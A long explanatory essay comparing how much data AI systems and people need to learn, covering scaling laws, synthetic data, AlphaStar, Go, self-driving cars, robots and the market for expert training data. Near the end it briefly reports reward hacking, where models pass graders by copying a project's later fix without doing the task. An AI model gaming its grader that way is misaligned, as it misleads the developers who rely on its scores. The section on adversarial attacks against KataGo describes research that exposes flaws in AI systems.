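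Frank found that the gap also widens as a child grows. In his model, a child gets closer to learning a word each time they hear it. If every hearing helped equally, doubling a child's age would double the odds that the child says a given word. The model lets the odds grow as age^κ, where κ = 1 means that every hearing helps equally. Frank fitted this formula to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese and got values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. For small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was around 1.

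A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day. Frank suggests that word learning speeds up because memory and processing speed improve with age, and because children use the words they know to work out new ones. He doubts that hearing simpler language first explains much, since parents do not usually adjust their speech to a child's level, and training language models on simple text first has not helped them. Part of the acceleration may come from learning to talk, because parents reported the words their children said, and the children may have understood more.

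### Evolution as pre-training

Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have given the child a head start equivalent to pre-training. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each carries 2 bits because it is one of four letters, which makes 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which would be one byte per letter.) The leading models take up terabytes. The brain has something like 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. That is 25,000 for every bit in the genome, so evolution cannot have stored the strength of each connection as training stores parameters.

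This limit is weaker than it looks, because inherited knowledge need not take the form of connection strengths. A person's 200 million tokens contain 8 × 10^8 bits at 4 bits per token, the figure that the LessWrong post uses for text. The genome holds 6 × 10^9 bits. Only part of it concerns the brain, and only 1 or 2 per cent of it codes for proteins, but it could still hold as much information as a large share of what a person learns from words. A small amount of inherited information can also save a lot of learning. For example, a tendency to see the world as objects that persist when out of sight would take up little of the genome, and children who inherited it would not have to learn it.

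Patel grants a similar point. He thinks evolution found good hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a learner learns) and good loss functions (the measures of error or success that it learns to improve). The equivalent of training the parameters then happens within a lifetime. He credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions mattered more.

The LessWrong post argues that the brain probably doesn't have a much better rule for adjusting its connections. The rules that neuroscientists have proposed are designed for slow, noisy cells that communicate mostly with their neighbours, and they perform worse than the standard methods on computer chips. Researchers have also looked for better training rules for more than a decade and found only moderate improvements.

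The evidence for innate rewards is stronger. In some video games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things right before scoring at all, and programs that learned only from the score used to make little or no progress. Agent57, a program that also earned reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection. This shows that a curiosity reward can make a skill learnable, but not that it makes learning fast. According to the post, human drives come from hundreds of millions of years of selection, in which each animal's life was a single trial. Developers may find simple drives such as curiosity by themselves, but could need a lot of computation to find the rest.

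### What children see and touch

Counting only words leaves out most of a child's experience. A child who learns the word "zebra" has usually seen the animal or a picture of it, while a model trained only on text has to work out what zebras are from other words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data by sight as a language model gets from text. The same assumptions give about 170 times by the age of 12.

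The LessWrong post lowers this estimate. LeCun assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 80 bits a second, but measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10. Each eye has about a million fibres, and the post adds only 20 per cent for the second eye because both eyes see nearly the same scene. That gives 1.2 × 10^7 bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before turning 12. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this estimate, the child has received 15 times as much information as a model trained on that text.

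That would reverse the comparison, but the number depends heavily on the unit. Patel also counts the senses and arrives at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still hundreds of times less than a leading model's training text. His figure works out to between thirty and a thousand tokens per waking second, while the post's works out to three million. Much of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, and the post has not removed all of that repetition. Nobody knows how much of this sensory input a learner can use.

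People blind from birth provide a better test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, points out in a comment on the post that they and deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Byrnes believes, though he hasn't checked the figure, that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain. If so, a person can lack nearly all of this data and still have general intelligence. Patel makes the same point, and adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

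This is good evidence that the volume of visual data doesn't explain human learning, but it doesn't justify counting only words. The post's guess is that hearing, touch and balance together might supply as much data as vision, in which case a blind person loses only half. Even on Byrnes's figure, the remaining 1 per cent is 2.4 × 10^13 bits, or 15 per cent of the large text collection. A blind child also handles objects, moves about and asks questions. One commenter on the post suggests that asking questions matters a great deal, because people can look for the information they lack and have their own mistakes corrected, whereas a model in pre-training reads whatever comes next. Byrnes also notes that if a child's images count, so should the images in the leading models' training data.

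### Knowledge brought to a new task

Many striking comparisons are between an experienced person and an untrained network. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, for instance, but only after some sixteen years of seeing and moving. In a 2018 experiment described in the post, Dubey and colleagues measured how much such prior knowledge helps. They removed the cues that people normally rely on from a simple video game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids dangers. In some versions, plain blocks replaced recognisable objects, or a textured background hid which surfaces the character could stand on. Another version turned the whole picture on its side, so that gravity seemed to pull sideways.

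Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers disguised the main visual cues to objects all at once, the time that people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The players explored almost at random, and many said that they had resorted to memorising moves. A learning program, tested on a smaller related game, took about as long whether or not the objects were recognisable, because it had never known what a ladder or a monster was. (It did slow down when things that worked alike no longer looked alike.)

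So familiar cues made people at least ten times faster in this game, and prior knowledge probably helps even more than that, since players without those cues could still see, navigate and expect objects to stay where they were. A program without that knowledge should need much more practice even if it learned equally well. A commenter mentions a supporting result from 2021, in which a program given notions of objects, physics, agents and goals learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people. However, people had to write those notions by hand, and the program didn't use deep learning.

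Accounting for prior knowledge does little to change the language comparison, which already counts every word a person has encountered since birth. The child in that comparison also starts from nothing, apart from whatever evolution and the senses provide. Prior knowledge explains why adults learn new games quickly, but not how they acquired that knowledge from so little data.

### How much a larger network would help

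The brain is also much larger than any language model, and larger models need less data. Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, against 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse does about the same work as a parameter, which nobody has established, the brain is twenty times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss shows how much this could explain:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

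N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. Call A/N^α the parameter term and B/D^β the data term. Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of training computation between N and D in the best possible way. Because training takes 6ND operations, making the model 1 per cent larger means using 1 per cent less text. The parameter term then falls by α per cent and the data term rises by β per cent. At the best division these two changes cancel, so

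α × (parameter term) = β × (data term)

The parameter term therefore equals β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) times the data term.

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of (1 + β/α) before the loss returns to its old value. If D′ is the smaller amount of text that this requires,

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

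D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The constants A, B and E have cancelled, so the saving depends only on the two exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues' own exponents need some care, because the formula they published fits their data poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of the original data points that they reconstructed from the colours of a published chart. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the printed constants too far, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The best ratio under the corrected formula is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) contains another fit to the Chinchilla data, and Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*,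 fitted the same formula to their own new models.

| Source of the exponents | α | β | Data saving with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

Patel estimates that making a network infinitely large would reduce the text it needs by a factor of about ten. None of the fitted scaling laws gives a reduction close to the factor of thousands or more that separates models from people. A brain is finite, so its size would give it a smaller reduction. With the corrected exponents, a network twenty times larger needs about a quarter of the text.

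The limit applies only to models trained in the most compute-efficient way. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, was not. With the corrected constants, its limited size adds 0.173 to the predicted loss and its limited data only 0.032. A network of unlimited size could reach the same loss on about 90 billion tokens, roughly 170 times fewer. Much of the training data therefore made up for parameters that Meta left out. The LessWrong post is right that the economics of running models accounts for part of the gap, but 90 billion tokens is still 450 times what a person encounters by adulthood.

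Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula can't quite establish this, because it measures how well a model predicts the next token, and according to the post, language models were already better than people at that in 2022. Nobody knows what loss corresponds to a person's command of language. The formula also describes ordinary training, in which the model sees each piece of text about once, and extending it to unlimited parameters goes far beyond the data it was fitted to.

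Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They used 200 million tokens, matching Patel's estimate for a person, and set no limit on computation. With standard methods, models that were too large or trained on the same text too many times began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues prevented this with a penalty on large parameter values about thirty times stronger than usual. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, and extrapolating to unlimited size gave a data saving of 2.29 times over the standard recipe. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models raised the projected saving to 5.17 times, and five models of 1.4 billion parameters each achieved 3.75 times. These savings are still small compared with the gap, although they add to some of what the Chinchilla formula predicts,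 because the standard recipe in this test already used large models and repeated text.

### One more skill

In 2021, people arguing about GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, noticed that they were using "sample efficiency" in two senses. Total sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs when starting from scratch. GPT-3 did badly on this, since it trained on 300 billion tokens and a person reads perhaps 300 million by the age of twenty. Marginal sample efficiency is how little data it takes to teach one more skill to a learner that already has many. GPT-3 looked much better on this measure, because it could often pick up a new text task from a few examples in the prompt.

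The distinction matters for the economic argument because a developer pays for general training once per model but pays for marginal learning each time it wants the model to do another job. If models learned each new skill as efficiently as people do, their total inefficiency would hardly matter. The LessWrong post takes the optimistic view that a current model can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, and that its existing knowledge helps it the way familiarity with ladders and monsters helps a video game player.

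Patel replies that each additional skill still takes a huge amount of expert data. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, yet companies that sell training data advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger papers and consultants to draft market research. By his account, each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. Reinforcement learning still needs these experts because it can strengthen a correct answer only if the model already has some chance of producing one.

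Kim and colleagues measured one such case. They started from a trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 24 per cent on three mathematics tests. Further training on 73 billion tokens of mathematical text, with an earlier team's method, raised this to 39 per cent. Kim and colleagues reached 41 per cent by repeating a 4-billion-token sample of that text and combining eight models. They used much less distinct text, but 4 billion tokens is still twenty times all the language a person meets by adulthood, and here it covered one subject, for a model that had already been trained on language. A larger model would probably have needed less.

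The optimistic examples mostly involve a different kind of learning from Patel's. A new programming interface usually recombines operations that the model already performs well, so the model can learn it from a description. To produce legal documents that a firm would accept, the model must become reliable at something it does only passably. How efficiently a model learns a new skill therefore depends on how different that skill is from the ones it already has, and a developer cannot assume that the model will learn the next job as efficiently as the last.

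### Paying for data with computation

Some programs do learn from human amounts of experience. EfficientZero V2 (2024) uses model-based reinforcement learning, which means it learns to predict how a game will respond to its actions. Before each move, it uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of play. As its predictions improve, it also reanalyzes old experience to learn more from it. In a standard test on 26 Atari games, each program gets 100,000 steps of practice per game, or about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, EfficientZero V2 had a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43. It beat the human score in 15 games, mostly those that reward fast reactions. In *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration before any reward, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

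Dreamer 4 (2025) applies the same idea to Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes thousands of correct steps. A network first learned to predict video of the game from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. A game-playing program then practised entirely inside these predictions and became the first to find diamonds without playing the real game during training. It did substantially better than earlier programs that had learned from 100 times as much data. Most of the recordings did not need labels showing which keys the players had pressed, because 100 labelled hours were nearly enough for the network to learn what each action did.

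Byrnes objects that imagined practice is still practice. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 games on a real board and simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person who rehearses something mentally has to stop attending to the world, and can't fit in millions of extra games. Counting only the real games is useful to a developer who is short of real data, but anyone comparing how brains and programs learn should count the simulated ones too.

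Developers have so far made little use of this method for language models. They have concentrated reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where running the real program takes less computation than predicting what it would do. For text, researchers have instead found ways for models to learn more from each document. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, trained a model to write a new document related to a given one and used it to expand the training set. They started with 10 billion real tokens, generated another 75 billion and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the mixture. This model answered questions better than one trained on the real text repeated, and the gain was 42 per cent of the gain from having 20 times as much real text. In a larger test with 50 billion real tokens, the gain was 48 per cent of that from having about ten times as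 much.

Yang and colleagues gave every model in a comparison the same number of training tokens, but that count leaves out the computation needed to generate the new documents. At 2N operations per token, generating 75 billion tokens adds about an eighth to the computation of the main training run, and training the model that writes them adds more. In the smaller test, 15 per cent of the new documents contained a factual error, compared with 2 per cent of the real ones.

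*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports data savings of 1.48 times from rephrasing documents and 1.80 times from inserting generated reasoning into them, using 200 million real tokens and 32 generated versions of each document. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest saving, 12.9 times on 100 million tokens. They kept many versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model during training, taught each version partly from the one before and combined their predictions. This took 960 passes over the text, or 96 billion tokens of processing, about 74 times the 1.3 billion that a single pass over 12.9 times as much fresh text would take.

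Combining models also makes each use more expensive, because every model in the group must process every token. For a developer with many users, the extra cost could exceed the savings on data. Distillation can remove most of that cost. Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage at an eighth of the running cost.

Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed local rule, before showing it any language. The model then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The method seemed to save both data and computation, and the LessWrong post cites it as an example of progress that requires nothing extra. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the benefit in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, but it vanished when they chose better starting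 values for some of the parameters. When total computation was fixed, using all of it on text always gave a loss at least as low as dividing it between patterns and text, even if the model had to reread the same 100 million tokens. The patterns helped only when the computation for them was added to that used for text, and this benefit was gone by a billion tokens of text.

How well these exchanges work for large models is uncertain. Qin and colleagues found that repeated or paraphrased text loses its value sooner as models and text collections grow. According to their fitted formula, unlimited repetition can give a model with 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter the equivalent of about twice its original text in additional data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the gain is about 0.6 times the original text. Both figures are extrapolated from models with at most 600 million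 parameters. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the saving stays steadier as the amount of text grows, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their method relies on combining models, whereas Qin and colleagues trained one at a time.

The savings overlap, since combining many models is a way of using more parameters. Even if a developer could multiply the sevenfold saving from unlimited size by the 13-fold saving from *q0*, today's open models would still need roughly a thousand times as much text as a person. Developers still have a growing reason to use more computation in order to need less text, because the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold each year and the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent, according to figures that Kim and colleagues cite.

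## Games, driving and robots: what inefficient training has produced

The fourth premise of the argument is that an inefficient learner can still perform as well as a person. Games, driving and robot manipulation test this premise outside language, and in each the program's practice can be compared with a person's.

### StarCraft II

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, usually for about ten minutes, and neither can see what the other is doing without sending units to look. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a program called AlphaStar to play it. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people by predicting players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, about 18.5 years of play. At that stage it was already better than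 84 per cent of ranked players. Twelve versions of it then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days, playing one another and saved copies of earlier versions. Three were the main players, one for each of the game's races (sides with different units), and the other nine searched for weaknesses in the main players or in the whole group.

The human games were essential. In a smaller experiment, the program scored 1,540 with full use of human games and 149 when it learned without them. The game's own "very easy" computer opponent scores 418 on the same scale.

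Estimates of the self-play range from 13,300 to 60,000 years. The lower figure follows from numbers that Vinyals and colleagues report. Each of the 12 learners processed about 50,000 steps of play a second and used every step twice, so it received about 25,000 new steps a second. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, calculate a matching rate of 195 steps a second for each of a learner's 128 processor cores. A step covers about 0.37 seconds of game time on average, so the total is

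12 × 25,000 × 0.37 × (44 × 86,400) ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 13,300 years

Yarrow Bouchard, who argues that human-level AI is far off, gives 60,000 years in *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* but shows no calculation. The number may come from an earlier version of the program. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced that version, reports that each player in a 14-day training run experienced up to 200 years of play, and 300 players with 200 years each would make 60,000. If Bouchard's number was calculated this way, it assumes that every player reached the maximum, and it describes a different training run from the one that produced the final program. The lower figure is therefore better supported.

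Neither number is the practice of a single player. Split among 12 players, 13,300 years is about 1,100 years each. A professional who has played ten hours a day for ten years has done the equivalent of about four years of continuous play, so AlphaStar used roughly 270 times as much practice per player and 3,200 times as much in total.

Human knowledge can replace some of this practice. Han and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained a similar program on about a fiftieth as much self-play. They wrote rules into its training about which units counter which others and which buildings each unit requires, things that people learn from the game's instructions and a few matches. The program won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, though it played only one race on one map and did not have to move a camera to see the map. When Han and colleagues tried AlphaStar's method with the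 same small amount of practice, the main player kept settling on one of two early attacks.

In the final test, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public servers. It saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. Each trained copy ran on a single consumer graphics card.

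AlphaStar did less well in unfamiliar situations. Blizzard, the game's publisher, changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test. Vinyals and colleagues did not retrain the program for the new maps, and entered it only on the four of the seven current maps it had been trained on. The rules allowed this, but a professional would have had to learn the other three before long. A 2019 forum post, also titled *AlphaStar*, describes a game in which the program walled in its own units with factories. The race it was playing can lift its buildings into the air, but AlphaStar destroyed a factory instead and began rebuilding it before the units could get out. According to the post, AlphaStar responded poorly to strategies that had not appeared in its training, and it almost never beat the top few players.

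Some leading players conjectured that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because they had learned to beat it. The Grandmaster league has only 200 players in each region, so the same people could meet it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues state that their test did not directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar was to repeated play, so it can't show whether these players were right. They stopped an earlier round of games when AlphaStar's anonymity broke down. The final version then played only 30 games with each race, spread over several accounts, which gave any one opponent little chance to study it. In the earlier matches, the professional player MaNa lost 5–0 and later beat a new version, but that version had trained for only seven days and had a less convenient view of the map.

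OpenAI Five, which also learned by self-play, beat the reigning world champions at the team game Dota 2 by 2–0 in April 2019. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out whether creative play could beat it consistently. Vinyals and colleagues report that it defeated 99.4 per cent of online players, under simplified rules and with a limited choice of characters.

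Dota also provides a test of whether AI learns inefficiently because its networks are too small. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) extrapolates from networks of different sizes to estimate that even one of unlimited width would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota practice as a person. The human figure of 50 to 500 hours is a crude guess, and people bring many intuitions to the game. But the result agrees with the language scaling laws, in which network size also explained only a small part of the gap.

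### Go

According to a rough comparison in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games of the board game Go against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo had about 2,000 times as much practice, and beat him 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and, after three days of training, won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

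Programs of this kind turned out to have a serious weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a freely available program that plays Go better than any person. They kept KataGo's parameters fixed and trained a second program to beat it, using less than a seventh of the computation used to train KataGo. An early version of this adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass at the wrong moment, which many Go players dismissed as a quirk of the scoring rules. A later version won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting by capturing stones. It let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

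The adversary was otherwise a poor player that amateurs could beat. But Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned its method and won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested this defence, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

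A superhuman program can have such a flaw and still keep its high rating. If the dangerous position arises in one of every 10,000 ordinary games, and the program loses 97 per cent of those, the flaw makes it lose about one game in 10,000, too few to affect its rating. But an opponent who can bring about the position every time will win 97 per cent of the games. More self-play does little to correct the flaw if the copies the program plays against never steer towards that position.

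The experiment was harsh in one respect, because KataGo's parameters were fixed and the adversary could exploit the same flaw repeatedly. Nobody can play a human champion millions of times while preventing him from learning, but such a search might find strange weaknesses in people too. But a champion would probably stop falling for this one after a few games, whereas KataGo's developers found that correcting it took much more than a few examples.

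### Driving

*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system, which a person has to supervise. These figures are only a rough measure of training, because the companies may not train on every mile and the cars kept driving after they had become competent.

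Patel argues that the gap is at least 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as practice. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's miles would take 330 million hours to drive, or 3,800 times as many, which fits Patel's estimate. But Waymo's driverless miles would take 9 million hours, about 100 times as many, so the estimate holds for Waymo only if simulated driving is included.

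Childhood experience clearly helps people learn to drive quickly, but it may not be the whole explanation. Steven Byrnes argues that if it were, a developer could let a general learning program explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read for the equivalent of 18 years, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He thinks no existing program could do this, because companies developing self-driving cars would have found it far easier than what they did.

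Simulation can fit the extra practice into days. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, from researchers at Apple, describes a program that learned to drive by sharing simulated roads with copies of itself, without any human driving data. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres, which is about 6,000 years of driving if the average speed was 30 kilometres an hour. The simulator can produce 42 years of experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, so the training would take about six days. According to the paper, the trained program averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, also in simulation.

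The best evidence from real roads is Waymo's analysis of those 270 million miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company chooses where its cars operate and is judging its own product, but the difference is large. The record is still too short for us to tell much about deaths. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have only three or four deaths over that distance.

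Waymo's cars were much less reliable in an unusual situation on the freeway. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. It says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, and its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

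A human driver who had never seen that particular closure would normally understand what a line of patrol cars meant. The incident also shows a disadvantage of copying one trained system into many cars. A person who misreads a road closure makes one mistake, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake wherever the situation arises. The company had to withdraw its whole fleet from freeways. A correction can also improve every car at once, but only after the developers have found and solved the problem.

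### The computer in the car

Driving programs may need so many miles of training partly because they have to be small enough to run on the car's own computer. A car can't rely on a distant data centre to steer it, because the connection may fail, and at 65 miles an hour the car travels about 15 metres during a half-second delay.

Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory. If the developers store each parameter in 4 bits, half a byte, the most it can hold is

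16 × 10^9 bytes × 2 parameters per byte = 32 billion parameters

The real limit is lower, because the car's computer also needs memory for camera images and intermediate results. A typical server for a leading language model has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, 70 times as much as the car's computer. Comparing synapses to parameters is doubtful, but if each synapse counts as one parameter, the driver's brain is more than 4,000 times larger than the largest model that would fit.

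If driving follows a formula like the one for language models in the last section, more miles reduce only the error caused by limited data. The error caused by the model's limited size remains, and it limits how reliable the software can be on a given car computer. As the software approaches that limit, each further improvement takes more driving than the last. A larger model might reach the same reliability with fewer miles, but every car would then need a more expensive computer.

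Nobody has shown that driving follows such a formula, or that model size is the current limit for Tesla or Waymo. But while both companies can use very large models in their data centres to simulate roads and train the driving software, they cannot run those models in the car. Some of the apparent inefficiency of learning to drive therefore comes from needing a model small enough to run there.

### Robots

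Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control within hours. The machines' joints and motors can therefore do far more than their software can make them do. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations to train that software, but Patel judged in June 2026 that this was still not enough for complex, open-ended tasks.

Unlike the software, the operator has used her own hands for decades and needs to learn only how the controls move the robot's. A robot that could draw on other experience to the same extent would still be very useful, and developers have made some progress towards one. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data, though it still made frequent mistakes. It had learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots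 doing household tasks, along with a much larger mixture of data from other robots and the web. In November 2025 the company described a later model, π*0.6, that improved by practising on real robots and learning from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this practice more than doubled the amount of work the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

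Both results are encouraging, but they concern only a few household and factory tasks. The first shows that a skill can carry over to a new room. The second suggests that robots still have to practise each task separately to become reliable, whereas a person who has learned to use one coffee machine can usually use another.

Robots have had little practice by the standards of the other cases, so their results don't show that wasteful learning has failed in robotics. Two million hours is about 230 years, a sixtieth of AlphaStar's self-play, and manipulating ordinary objects is a much broader skill than playing one video game. More practice is hard to get because a real robot practises at the speed of the physical world, whereas DeepMind could run 192,000 matches of StarCraft at once. Giving robots 13,300 years of experience in 44 days would take about 110,000 of them working around the clock,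 with people to reset the scene when objects fell. Simulators help, but they model cloth, liquids and gripping fingers less accurately than moving cars.

Patel says robotics is not already an enormous industry because AI learns inefficiently. That is probably a major reason, but robots also have to be cheap, durable and safe around people. If learning were the only obstacle, companies could already make money on a large scale with remotely operated robots, but that business still seems small.

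### How far the premise holds

Go, StarCraft and city driving support the premise that inefficient learning can produce a system that performs at human level. In each case, a computer could simulate the task and score the result, so the developer could make up for inefficient learning with a huge amount of practice. Robot manipulation is much harder to simulate and score, and the premise remains unproved there. Cheap simulation was not always enough, since AlphaStar also depended on human games, but without it the developer has to pay for every hour of practice.

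These systems reached human level on the situations their tests happened to contain. A rating or a crash rate is an average, so a rare weakness has little effect on it. Relying on the average is reasonable for a taxi service if the rare situations stay rare and do little harm, since passengers benefit from a lower crash rate. The average is a poor guide when an opponent is looking for the weakness, as in Go, or when the system moves somewhere the rare situation is common.

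Human experts can also adapt to a new map, an odd opponent or a closed road, often within a few attempts. In these systems, the developers did the adapting. The break-even calculation should include the cost of that work along with the cost of training, and it recurs with every change that the trained system cannot handle. The rules of Go have barely changed in centuries, so a developer could train a system once and use it indefinitely. Roads change every day, and although Waymo's cars can already handle most of those changes, the company has to keep paying engineers to deal with the rest.

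## What training data costs and where it does not exist

Programs that play Go or StarCraft can practise cheaply because a computer runs the game and keeps the score. No such simulator exists for an accountant's or a lawyer's work. Before a model can practise it, people have to demonstrate the work, build software to practise on and decide what counts as a good result. A learner with poor sample efficiency needs thousands of examples, so people have to be paid to do this thousands of times.

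### The text that developers got for free

Developers collect pre-training text from the web and have so far paid almost nobody for it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, for 3.85 dollars an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word. They deliberately chose low figures. At this rate, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost 85,560 dollars to write, while its publisher spent 32 million on the fifteenth edition. Even so, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated that the text would cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. For DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train, the ratio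 was 6,000.

By the same method, typing the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would take 6 billion hours and cost $24 billion. Typing the 200 million tokens that a person takes in by adulthood would cost about $320,000.

Developers don't pay these sums, because people had already written the text for other reasons. Kandpal and Raffel think developers should compensate the writers, though they acknowledge the objection that an engineer who learns something from a blog post owes its author nothing. The estimate matters to the economic argument because it shows how much developers got for free where people happened to practise a skill in writing online, whereas they have to buy examples of other skills.

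### Buying examples of one more skill

Mercor is one of the companies that sell them. It recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to help train models for customers that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026). According to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, 2026), Mercor took in 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, and its June revenue was equivalent to 2 billion dollars a year. About 91 per cent of the half-year's revenue came from developers of general-purpose models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. In November its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced new investment that valued the company at 20 billion dollars and said its network had more than five million experts (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire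 economy*, 2026).

Some of these experts write demonstrations, worked examples for the model to imitate. A banker might build a financial model step by step, explaining each choice. Others write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading work that no simple program can check. A rubric for a merger report might give credit for noticing that a major contract ends if the company changes hands. Another model then grades each attempt against the rubric.

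Suppliers also build reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and receive a score. Barber and Denain, who gathered information for Epoch AI from 18 people in the business, describe an imitation of a Bloomberg terminal, the system financial analysts use to look up market data. One task is to find the five-year growth rate of each company on a list, and an automatic grader checks the answers against the correct ones.

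A grader is hard to get right because models find ways to score well without doing the task. In a programming environment, for example, a model may look through the project's later history and copy the fix. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed named it as a top concern. A task must be neither too easy nor too hard, because the algorithm learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time before training on it.

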